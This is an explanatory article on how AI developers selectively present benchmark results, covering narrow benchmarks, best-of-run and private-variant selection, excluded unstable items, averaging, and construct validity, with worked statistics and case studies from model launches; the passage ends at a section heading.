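# Selective presentation in AI evaluation: narrow benchmarks, excluded unstable prompts and averaged multilingual scores

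## What is selective presentation, and where does it enter an evaluation?

Developers and outside testers use benchmarks to measure what AI models can do and to compare them. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. A single evaluation can produce thousands of graded answers across many benchmarks and settings, and the public sees a small part of them. A release announcement, the blog post or press release that introduces a new model, usually gives one headline score per benchmark. The system card, a longer document on the model's tests, limits and risks, gives more but seldom everything.

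Selective presentation means selecting or summarizing accurate results in a way that supports a stronger conclusion than the full results would. A developer may present a narrow benchmark as evidence of general capability, leave out prompts on which the model's results are unstable, or give one average for many languages. Sometimes a low score supports the developer's conclusion. For example, a developer that wants to show its model is harmless can report only the setting in which the model did worst on a test of hacking skill.

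Criticism of benchmarks has grown quickly. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 100 critical papers from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They sorted the complaints into nine groups, including poor documentation, narrow scope, commercial incentives, gaming, and weak construct validity (whether a test measures what its makers claim). They put cherry-picking under gaming and trace it to missing documentation, because outsiders rarely get what they need to repeat a test. One team in the review examined 24 language-model benchmarks and found that only four came with scripts for replicating the results. Eriksson and her co-authors collected papers by following citations from well-known critiques, so their review is useful for identifying what can go wrong but is weak evidence of how often it does.

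### Choosing the test and its conditions

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores 80% on a benchmark of 500 items. That figure depends on several decisions, each of which the developer could have made or revised after seeing results.

Selective presentation can begin with the choice of benchmarks. A developer can run thirty and show the twelve on which its model leads. It can also choose which version of the model to test. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team behind Llama 4 had used different models for different benchmarks. "Results were fudged a little bit," he said. LeCun was critical of the company, but if his account is right, each score could be accurate for the version tested even though no single version earned all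 of them.

Selective presentation can also enter through the choice of test items. Evaluators often run only part of a benchmark to save money, which is harmless if they draw that part at random beforehand. But if they choose it after seeing the results, they can keep the subjects in which the model is strong.

The wording of the prompt is another choice, and there is no standard wording. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research organisation Epoch AI compared four popular code libraries for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and found different instructions in nearly all of them. When Epoch AI varied prompts and settings for one open model, gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, that spread could be due to chance, but a developer that tried every setting could still publish the 80% score.

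The usual safeguard is to tune the prompt on one set of items and compute the final score on another. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls neglecting this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this work. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

The harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits under which a model runs on a benchmark. It matters most when the model has to take actions, not just answer questions. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, switching the scaffold (the part of the harness that runs the model as an agent and gives it tools) changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A developer can look for the harness that best suits its own model and test rival models on a standard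 one.

### Running the model

Two runs under identical conditions can still give different scores, because language models answer partly by chance. A model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random, which is called sampling. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is: at 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities, at lower values it picks the more likely tokens more often, and at zero it always takes the most likely one. The random seed is the number from which the software generates its random draws, so the same seed should give the same draws. Even at temperature zero a model is not fully repeatable, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, because factors such as how a provider batches requests also affect the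 output.

Changing the temperature can also change the same model's expected score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines a true/false test on which a model's chances of answering each item correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. At temperature 1, its expected score is 67%. At temperature 0, the model always answers correctly on items where its chance was above 1/2 and always answers incorrectly on the rest, which raises its expected score to 75%.

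The items bring in chance of their own. A benchmark's 500 items stand in for all the similar items its makers might have written, and a different 500 would have given a somewhat different score. Statisticians call this sampling error. For a score *p* on *n* independent items, each marked right or wrong once, the standard error gives the typical size of the chance variation:

standard error = √( *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

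The standard error for a score of 80% on 500 items is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Another model that scores 82% on a benchmark of this size may therefore be no better.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, which fails when several questions concern one passage or when one question appears in many languages. Translating a benchmark therefore adds much less evidence than the number of new items suggests. For MGSM, a mathematics benchmark with 250 questions, each in ten languages, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points when he treated all 2,500 items as independent and 1.62 points when he allowed for the shared questions.

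The developer also decides how many times to run the model and which run to report. Averaging several runs reduces the noise, whereas reporting only the best run raises the score by selecting for lucky variation. The best of ten random draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. For the 80% model, reporting the best of ten runs on the same 500 items would therefore add at most about 2.8 points on average. The gain is that large only if the model has the same 80% chance of solving each item; a model that always solves the same 400 items and always fails the other 100 gains nothing.

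Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this effect on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous answers. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, they secretly entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. They also found that the leaderboard's operators let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred, and they counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The team had no access to the scores of Meta's variants, so how much Meta gained is unknown, but this doesn't affect the result from the identical copies.

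### From graded answers to a chart

Automated grading turns the answers into marks. A program searches multiple-choice responses for a letter and runs tests on code. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use a second language model as the judge. A developer that sees its model lose marks for odd formatting may be right to loosen the search rule, but it can do so without checking whether its rivals lost marks in the same way. It can also change the judge, which Epoch AI says can have a sizable effect on the score.

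Evaluators may also exclude items before computing a score, because the items are faulty, the connection to the model fails, or the answers change from run to run. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. Depending on the results for the 23 missing problems, a model's score on all 500 could vary by 4.6 percentage points. Evaluators who already know the results can decide which failures to count against the model and which to exclude as "technical". Even honest evaluators can treat failures differently from one test to another. In its experiment on companies that host models, Epoch AI counted a request that kept failing as a wrong answer, while for its public results it normally repeats requests until no errors remain.

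Selection can enter next when an evaluator combines scores. With several attempts at each item, an evaluator may report the mean, the majority verdict, or the share of items solved at least once. With several languages, the usual summary is the macro-average, the mean of the per-language scores with every language counted equally. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends choosing a summary by purpose, for example mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk. An evaluator can compute all of these summaries from the same results and publish whichever looks best.

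Last, someone draws the chart, chooses which rival models to include, and decides whether to show error bars. Without error bars, a reader will take any difference in height for a difference in ability, which is often a mistake. For example, *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, re-analyses one public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

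### Fabrication, contamination and honest error

US federal rules, as reproduced by Northern Kentucky University, define fabrication as making up data or results. Selective presentation is easy to distinguish from fabrication because it uses real data and results. Falsification is closer, because the federal definition includes "omitting data or results" when the omission makes the research record inaccurate. A severe case of selective presentation could therefore count as falsification, and there is no sharp line between the two. However, these rules were written for publicly funded research and usually don't cover a company's product announcement.

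Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, corrupts the answers before there is any score to select. Eriksson and colleagues recount a 2023 test in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems that a competition website had posted before 5 September 2021, but none posted later. If a developer published every result, that would end selective presentation, at least for readers with time to go through them all, but the results could still mislead readers if the model had memorised the questions.

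Selective presentation also differs from honest error, in which the published number is wrong and a correction replaces it. The numbers in a selective presentation are correct, so fixing the problem means changing the selection or the conclusion that the developer draws from it.

Questionable practices in machine-learning evaluation, bad practices that fall short of fraud, mostly belong to three families. Contamination is any way that test material influences the model. Cherrypicking is choosing among runs, settings or benchmarks to make a system look good. Misreporting is giving a misleading account of what the evaluators did or found. Making general claims from narrow benchmarks is misreporting. Reporting a single multilingual average that gives a false picture of the separate languages is also misreporting, unless the developer tried several averages and kept the best, which is cherrypicking.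 Excluding unstable prompts is cherrypicking if the evaluator drops items until the model wins, and misreporting if the evaluator fixed the rule beforehand but leaves it out of the headline claim.

### Why intent is not part of the definition

A safety test might contain 500 harmful requests, including 50 that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with. The evaluators exclude those 50 because a single verdict on such a prompt means little. They explain this in a footnote and report that the model refused 96% of the remaining 450. But if the model complies half the time on the excluded requests, it complies with 8.6% of the full set, more than double the 4% implied by the headline figure. The evaluators had a respectable reason and disclosed the exclusion, but a reader who sees only the headline is misled as much as if they had intended to deceive.

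Intent is also very hard to establish from outside. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025), US guidance for institutions that investigate research misconduct, recommends checking raw data and laboratory notebooks, looking for a pattern across earlier papers, and asking whether most of the errors moved the data towards the hypothesis. Readers who see only a bar chart can't make these checks. Evaluators may also deceive themselves before they mislead anyone else, since each adjustment can look like a repair when they make it, particularly if they look for faults only after a disappointing result.

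Because the definition leaves out intent, it needs the comparison with the full results to exclude ordinary summaries. Every summary selects, but a summary is not selective presentation if readers draw the conclusion from it that the full results support.

Many people who act on benchmark scores are in the same position as that headline reader. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards institute NIST, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Chatbot Arena's rankings carry great weight with journalists and academic researchers, according to Singh and colleagues. Regulators have begun to rely on benchmarks too. Eriksson and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, under which benchmarks help to show whether high-risk systems are accurate and robust, and to decide which general-purpose models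 pose a systemic risk. They conclude that benchmarks are not yet fit to provide such assurances on their own.

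## Which benchmarks do developers show, and what do they say the scores mean?

Developers now announce most new results in press releases and blog posts rather than peer-reviewed papers, so the benchmarks in those announcements largely determine what the public learns about a model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists the benchmarks that eleven prominent developers presented in 2025. Seven of the developers are Western (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The researchers read the main announcement for each of 139 model releases and recorded by hand every benchmark it mentioned. They found 231 benchmarks, though 27 releases mentioned none.

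### Few benchmarks in common

Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, was the most common, but it appeared in only 46.8% of releases. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Someone comparing two new models will therefore often find few tests that both developers report.

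This doesn't show that developers were hiding bad results. The survey includes image and video generators as well as chatbots, and these need different tests. Also, 28.1% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, so developers had had only months to adopt them. Baack and colleagues could record only what developers chose to show, so they can't tell whether a developer left out a benchmark because its model did badly or because the developer never ran the test.

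Developers also increasingly write the tests themselves. Across all 231 benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. In 36 cases, a developer reported its own model's score on a benchmark it had wholly or partly created, and ten of these cases involved OpenAI. Developers have good reasons to do this, since older tests become too easy and a developer may know best what its customers need. But it also means the company with the most to gain from a high score decides what the test covers.

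Published criticism seems to have little effect on which benchmarks developers choose. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that peer-reviewed literature contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in the survey came after that estimate.

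### One benchmark, several labels

Developers may describe the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench's creators present it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that included it used that label. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have put it under "reasoning". xAI switched from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence" between releases, and Alibaba has used several headings, including "text". Labelling a score "reasoning" suggests a much broader ability than labelling it "coding", although some of these labels are defensible because solving programming problems does take reasoning.

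Tests of general knowledge and reasoning get the broadest labels, and 74.5% of the announcements showed at least one of the five most popular of these tests. Baack and colleagues looked up which subjects these five cover, leaving out MMMLU, which is a translation of MMLU. The technical share in the table below is the sum of their figures for science, mathematics, engineering and computing.

| Benchmark | Technical share | Largest subjects |
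|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 100% | chemistry 47%, physics 43%, biology 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 82% (including medicine) | mathematics 41%, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10% |
| MMMU | 49% | engineering 26%, science 23%, medicine 17% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | mathematics 11%, physics 11%, chemistry 9%, law 9% |
| MMLU | 33% | technical subjects 33%, humanities 23%, "other" 23%, social sciences 21% |

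Baack and colleagues conclude that all five benchmarks focus heavily on technical subjects. That is clearly right for the first two but overstated for MMLU, where two thirds of the questions are on non-technical subjects. The imbalance matters most for GPQA Diamond, which is the second most popular benchmark overall and the most popular among Western developers, because 90% of its questions are on chemistry and physics. Its creators also had a different purpose, which was to provide questions for experiments on how people can supervise a model whose answers they can't easily check. Labeling it a test of general ability doesn't establish that a high score is evidence of that ability.

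The survey covers a single year, so it can't show how habits have changed. It leaves out system cards and technical papers, which probably explains why Baack and colleagues found no benchmark on bias or safety. One author assigned all the benchmarks to categories and the other two reviewed the choices, so the survey doesn't measure how often independent annotators would have agreed. This affects the findings about what the benchmarks test more than the counts of how many developers used each one.

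### A strong result in the text, weaker ones in the table

Selection can also happen within a single document, as in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). In the introduction, OpenAI says that GPT-5 excels at long-running tasks and supports this with a score of 96.7% on τ2-bench telecom. τ2-bench is Sierra's customer-service test, in which the model uses software tools to solve a simulated customer's problem. OpenAI gives the telecom result three times in the text. It lists the results for the other two parts of the test, retail and airline, in a table at the end, along with those of its older model o3.

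| Part of τ2-bench | GPT-5 | o3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 96.7% | 58.2% | +38.5 |
| Retail | 81.1% | 80.2% | +0.9 |
| Airline | 62.6% | 64.8% | −2.2 |
| Mean of the three | 80.1% | 67.7% | +12.4 |

The airline difference is small enough that it could be chance, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse than o3. But two of the three parts show no clear improvement, and on one of them GPT-5 fails more than a third of the time. Someone who read only OpenAI's claim that the model can "reliably chain together dozens of tool calls" would expect better results.

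OpenAI did have a reason to emphasize telecom, since a new and difficult test is a sensible place to look for progress. Sierra had published that part only two months earlier to show that models struggle when the customer can also change things, and no model in Sierra's tests had scored above 49%. OpenAI also disclosed a great deal, including the names of the 23 programming tasks it omitted from another benchmark. So this is a mild case of selective presentation, and anyone who reads to the end can correct for it.

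### How large a lead can selection create?

Suppose two equally good models take the same 20 benchmarks. Each score includes independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is about the standard error of a score of 80% on 500 items. One model's lead over the other is the difference between two noisy scores, so its standard deviation is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83 points. The leads average about zero across all 20 benchmarks.

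Now the developer of one model publishes only the five benchmarks on which its lead is largest. In a sample of 20 draws from a normal distribution, the five highest are on average 1.87, 1.41, 1.13, 0.92 and 0.75 standard deviations above the mean. The average of these is 1.21, so:

average published lead ≈ 1.21 × 2.83 ≈ 3.4 points

The other developer can do the same with its own five best benchmarks. Each developer would then show its model leading by about 3.4 points, using only accurate scores. Even a model that is truly 1 point worse on every benchmark would appear to lead by about 2.4 points.

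The average lead depends on how much choice the developer has. It rises to about 4.5 points if the developer picks its best five benchmarks from 40, and falls to about 2.2 if it has to publish ten of the 20. The lead also depends on the assumption that noise is independent. Two models that answer the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong, which makes the difference between their scores less noisy. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the lead from publishing the best five of 20 falls from 3.4 to 2.4 points.

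Models also have real strengths and weaknesses, which give a developer more to select from. Suppose that, on top of the original noise, the true difference between the models varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 3 points, still averaging zero. The five largest leads then average about 5 points, and slightly more than half of that would remain if someone retested both models on new questions of the same kind. Retesting can therefore expose the part of a lead that came from noise, but not the part that came from choosing favourable benchmarks.

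### Many private variants, one public score

Private testing on Chatbot Arena is the best-documented case of developers selecting among versions of a model. Singh and colleagues traced the anonymous models in a sample of votes from January to March 2025. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, 10 to Google and none to an academic lab. Including the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43.

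The Arena gives each model a rating based on users' votes. If model A is rated *d* points above model B, its expected chance of winning a vote between them, ignoring ties, is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points about 52%. The method assumes that each rating is an unbiased estimate, but the highest of several ratings is biased.

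Singh and colleagues simulated how much testing several variants raises the best score, but their figures are inconsistent. They give a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in their description of the simulation. On the real leaderboard, their identical copies had scored 17 points apart. Two different candidate versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of 38 points, with nine other models between them. The margins of error on those two ratings were wide, between 18 and 29 points.

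LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the 100-point figure came from a spread between variants that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. By its own analysis, the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also said the identical copies' ratings had overlapping confidence intervals. LMArena denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It sees helping developers find their best model as a good thing.

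Noise alone could plausibly produce the 11-point figure. A rating based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 such ratings would on average be about 14 points too high. The larger figures in the simulation may include real differences between variants, and LMArena is right that picking a better model is not an error. But the point about confidence intervals doesn't answer the objection, because the intervals of two identical models should usually overlap, and a developer that can see both ratings can still publish the higher one. On this leaderboard, those 17 points made a difference of several places.

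New votes also correct only for luck. If a developer chooses or trains a variant to suit the tastes of Arena users, the high rating may last, even if people with other needs wouldn't share the preference. New votes for the tested variant are also of little use if the company releases a different model, as Meta did with Llama 4. In an April 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena's operators said that Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the publicly available version to the leaderboard and promised to update their rules.

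Knowing the number of private variants isn't enough to correct for the selection, because variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Testing 27 near-copies gives a developer far fewer chances of a lucky score than testing 27 unrelated models would. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how large a lead the published variant needs before it is good evidence that the developer has any model better than a given rival. Depending on how similar the variants are, testing 27 of them raises the required lead by as much as testing 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders don't know the similarity either, so the paper gives a curve that shows, for each level of similarity, how many hidden variants the developer could have tested before the published lead stopped being good evidence.

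They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages scores on six benchmarks. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better even if nobody had tested private variants, so hidden selection hardly matters for those pairs. In one of the remaining three, the gap would also be too small if the developer had tried just three variants.

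The operators of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, have tightened some of their rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy dated 30 April, a model tested anonymously and then released keeps a "preliminary" score until it collects enough new votes. A developer that offers early public access to a model through the site must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If it releases a different one, the operators remove the model until they can retest it. The April policy also let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for public testing, but an undated and apparently newer version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits that line.

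Under both versions, developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw any they choose. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every variant's score and to set a public limit on the number tested, for example three at a time, but the rules include neither measure.

### Independent reruns

The individual scores that developers publish usually seem accurate. Epoch AI tested one leading model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond and compared its results with the published scores.

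| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. Llama 4 Maverick also came within 3 points, even though Yann LeCun later called the Llama 4 results "fudged".

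The comparison can rule out large exaggerations but not small ones. Epoch AI's standard errors range from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a difference had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. The score for Mistral Large came from a third party, because Mistral hadn't published one. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference is 1.1 points. That could be chance or a slight advantage from favourable settings.

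GPQA Diamond is also an easy case to check. Its questions are fixed and multiple-choice, and so many developers report it that a badly inflated score would stand out. Epoch AI warns that the result may not carry over to other benchmarks. Outsiders can't rerun an internal test if the developer keeps its questions private. A rerun can confirm a score, but it doesn't explain why the developer chose to show it. If Epoch AI had confirmed GPT-5's 96.7% on telecom exactly, the text of OpenAI's announcement would still have left out the airline result.

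### Two launches in September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 as an improvement on June's Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had introduced Fable 5 as "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks of AI capability". Two days after Fable 5.1, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and the best yet for software engineering. Readers would probably name a different leading model depending on which company's announcements they read.

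OpenAI's own results table has 40 rows, and 17 of them include a score for Fable 5.1. Astra does better in 15 of the 17. The two exceptions are both broad tests, which matters for a claim to be the most intelligent model:

- On the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 has 65.7 and Astra 61.2. Two other Anthropic models also beat Astra.
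- On Humanity's Last Exam, with tools allowed, Fable 5.1 has 65.0% and Astra 57.2%.

The text of the announcement mentions neither result. It leads with tests on which Astra scored close to 100%, such as ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well a model handles unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 99.9% on that test, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. On the Intelligence Index, Astra gained only 0.3 points over GPT-5.6 Sol. Both comparisons are accurate, but they give very different impressions of how much better the new model is.

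The claim about software engineering also has mixed support. Astra leads in three of the six coding rows. In the other three, an Anthropic model other than Fable 5.1 leads by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Astra's largest lead, 6.1 points, is on an internal OpenAI test of database migration. Its other two leads are 2.1 and 0.3 points. Given how noisy such scores are, the table suggests that Astra was roughly level with Anthropic's best models at coding, with a possible advantage on some kinds of task.

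Some of the comparisons are also hard to interpret. Fable 5.1 has no score in 23 of the 40 rows. The short time between the launches may explain many of these missing scores, and OpenAI comments on three of them in a footnote. Eight rows are tests that OpenAI labels as internal. OpenAI reports the scores as "the maximum at any effort", the best result across settings that control how long a model reasons. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do at its best, but it also favors lucky results. With four equally good settings and independent noise of 2 points, taking the maximum would add about 2 points on average, more than the gap between Astra and its closest rival in four of the six coding rows.

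Anthropic's short descriptions are harder to check. Its web page *Claude Fable 5.2* calls Fable 5.1 "our most capable model for coding and knowledge work", which compares it only with Anthropic's other models. Taken literally, this doesn't contradict OpenAI's claims. The page also says the newer Fable 5.2 is "setting a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences", which sounds like a comparison with every developer's models. Techzine's *GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's answer to Fable, begins rolling out* described Astra as a close rival to Fable, which fits OpenAI's coding results better than OpenAI's own description does.

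## When is a benchmark score evidence of general capability?

Benchmarks contain particular questions, but developers usually use the scores to support claims about something broader, such as coding, reasoning or intelligence. Suppose a model scores 95% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems, and its developer concludes that the model is good at reasoning. The conclusion depends on four claims, each broader than the last:

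1. The model did well on these items.
2. The items represent a wider task, solving grade-school word problems.
3. Success at the task shows an ability, mathematical reasoning.
4. The ability is general, so the model will also reason well about other things.

Evaluators need correct answer keys and reliable grading to know that the model did well on the items. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong describes three common faults: ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys, and grading errors, such as a program that expects "4" and rejects "4.00". Checking by hand takes a lot of work, since a benchmark like MMLU has about 14,000 questions. Wrong keys lower the strongest models' scores most, because these models most often give the right answer and lose marks for it.

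How well a benchmark's items represent the task depends on how its creators chose them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, the school mathematics competition. Contestants can't use calculators, so the organizers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models. The score's standard error doesn't account for this problem, because it is calculated as if the items were a random sample of the task.

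Even a well-sampled task may not reflect the ability the developer has in mind. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose creators copied the questions from a popular tutorial website. The scores barely change from run to run, but the top models are the ones that had the website in their training data, and they are remembering solutions rather than working them out. Adding more questions from the same website would make the scores more precise without fixing this problem.

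Evidence that an ability is general has to come from tasks unlike those in the benchmark. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) uses GPQA as its example of a rigorous benchmark that people often cite to support inflated claims about reasoning. GPQA covers a narrow range of science questions. The brief recommends that policymakers compare what a company claims with what the company tested.

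### Construct validity and its parts

A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as a person's extraversion or a model's reasoning ability. Construct validity, an idea psychologists developed in the 1950s, is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab adopts Denny Borsboom's strict definition, under which a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. A reasoning test could fail the first condition because "reasoning" is a loose name for several unrelated abilities, or the second because reasoning is a single ability that has little effect on the test's scores.

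Researchers can't directly observe the capability behind a score, so they collect several kinds of evidence for it. One kind is content validity, which means that the test items cover the whole construct. A test of "coding ability" that only asks models to complete Python functions has poor content validity because it leaves out debugging, system design and code review. Experts have to judge this by reading the items, since no statistic can reveal a topic that the creators left out.

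Convergent validity means that tests of the same construct agree. If GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Discriminant validity means that tests of different constructs agree less. If GSM8K scores correlated with scores on a common-sense test as strongly as with MATH scores, it would be hard to argue that GSM8K measures anything specifically mathematical.

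A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores predict later results that people care about. For example, a benchmark for coding assistants has predictive validity if the assistants with high scores turn out to be the most useful to programmers at work.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, were early in applying this kind of criticism to AI. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. The paper compares the museum to GLUE and ImageNet, which researchers treated as measures of general progress in language and vision. Raji and colleagues argue that neither benchmark can represent "language understanding" or "visual understanding" as a whole, because any dataset is finite and specific.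 They accept that benchmarks are useful but object to describing them as general.

No benchmark can contain every task, but a sample can be informative about things outside it. Pollsters, for example, interview a thousand people to learn about millions. However, they can choose those people at random from a known population, whereas nobody has a list of all intellectual tasks to sample from. So whether a benchmark score predicts performance on other tasks is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between benchmarks.

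### How benchmark creators justify their tests

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often benchmark creators provide this kind of evidence. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, cut those to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, then answered a fixed set of questions about each.

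| What the creators did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the concept they were testing | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared their benchmark with others for similar concepts | 35.2% |
| Drew at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

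About a fifth of the papers did not define the concept they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions given to be contested, such as those of "harmlessness". These figures imply that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept.

The review also looked for convenience sampling, the use of whatever data was easiest to get. It was the only source of items in 12.3% of the papers. The review gives inconsistent figures for papers that used it for only some items. Its results section mentions "another 27.0%", which would make 39.3% in all, but its recommendations give 27.0% as the total.

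These percentages are approximate, because most papers had one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement matters more for judgment calls, such as whether a definition is contested, than for whether a paper contains a statistical test. The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Because it measures what creators reported, a benchmark with no reported definition or error bars could still be a good test, though users would have little reason to assume so.

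Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark creators should define the concept, measure it without testing unrelated skills such as output formatting, and choose representative items. They should acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse and check for contamination. They should also compare models statistically, analyse the errors, and explain why the benchmark is relevant to the concept.

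The paper applies its checklist to GSM8K and concludes that the benchmark is generally valid for grade-school mathematics. Its creators wrote the questions from scratch, described the intended task clearly and reported results over several runs. But they didn't analyse errors, and models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues are less satisfied when people extend the claim from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". So in the example at the start, a 95% score would support the claim about word problems if the developer had ruled out contamination, but it wouldn't support the claim about reasoning in general.

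### A bias test that may measure reading comprehension

BBQ is a multiple-choice benchmark for social bias. Many of its questions deliberately leave out the information needed to answer them. In one, a grandfather and a grandson are trying to book an Uber, and a model that relies on age stereotypes might assume that the grandfather is having trouble. If the text doesn't show who is having trouble, the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

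Stanford researchers, including Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong, suggest that the bias benchmark BBQ comes closer to measuring reading comprehension than bias. A Chinese-language news report, 林 (2026), *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂*, summarises their reasoning. A biased model that is good at spotting trick questions will choose "don't know" and appear unbiased, while an unbiased model that misses the trick will pick one of the people and appear biased. Koyejo also said that benchmarks with the same purpose often contradict each other, which would be a failure of convergent validity.

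This argument shows how reading ability could distort BBQ scores, but not how much of the difference between real models' scores comes from it. If most of the difference does, BBQ scores should correlate strongly with scores on reasoning tests. Researchers can check this with the same statistical methods that others use to defend benchmarks.

### Why one score can still predict others

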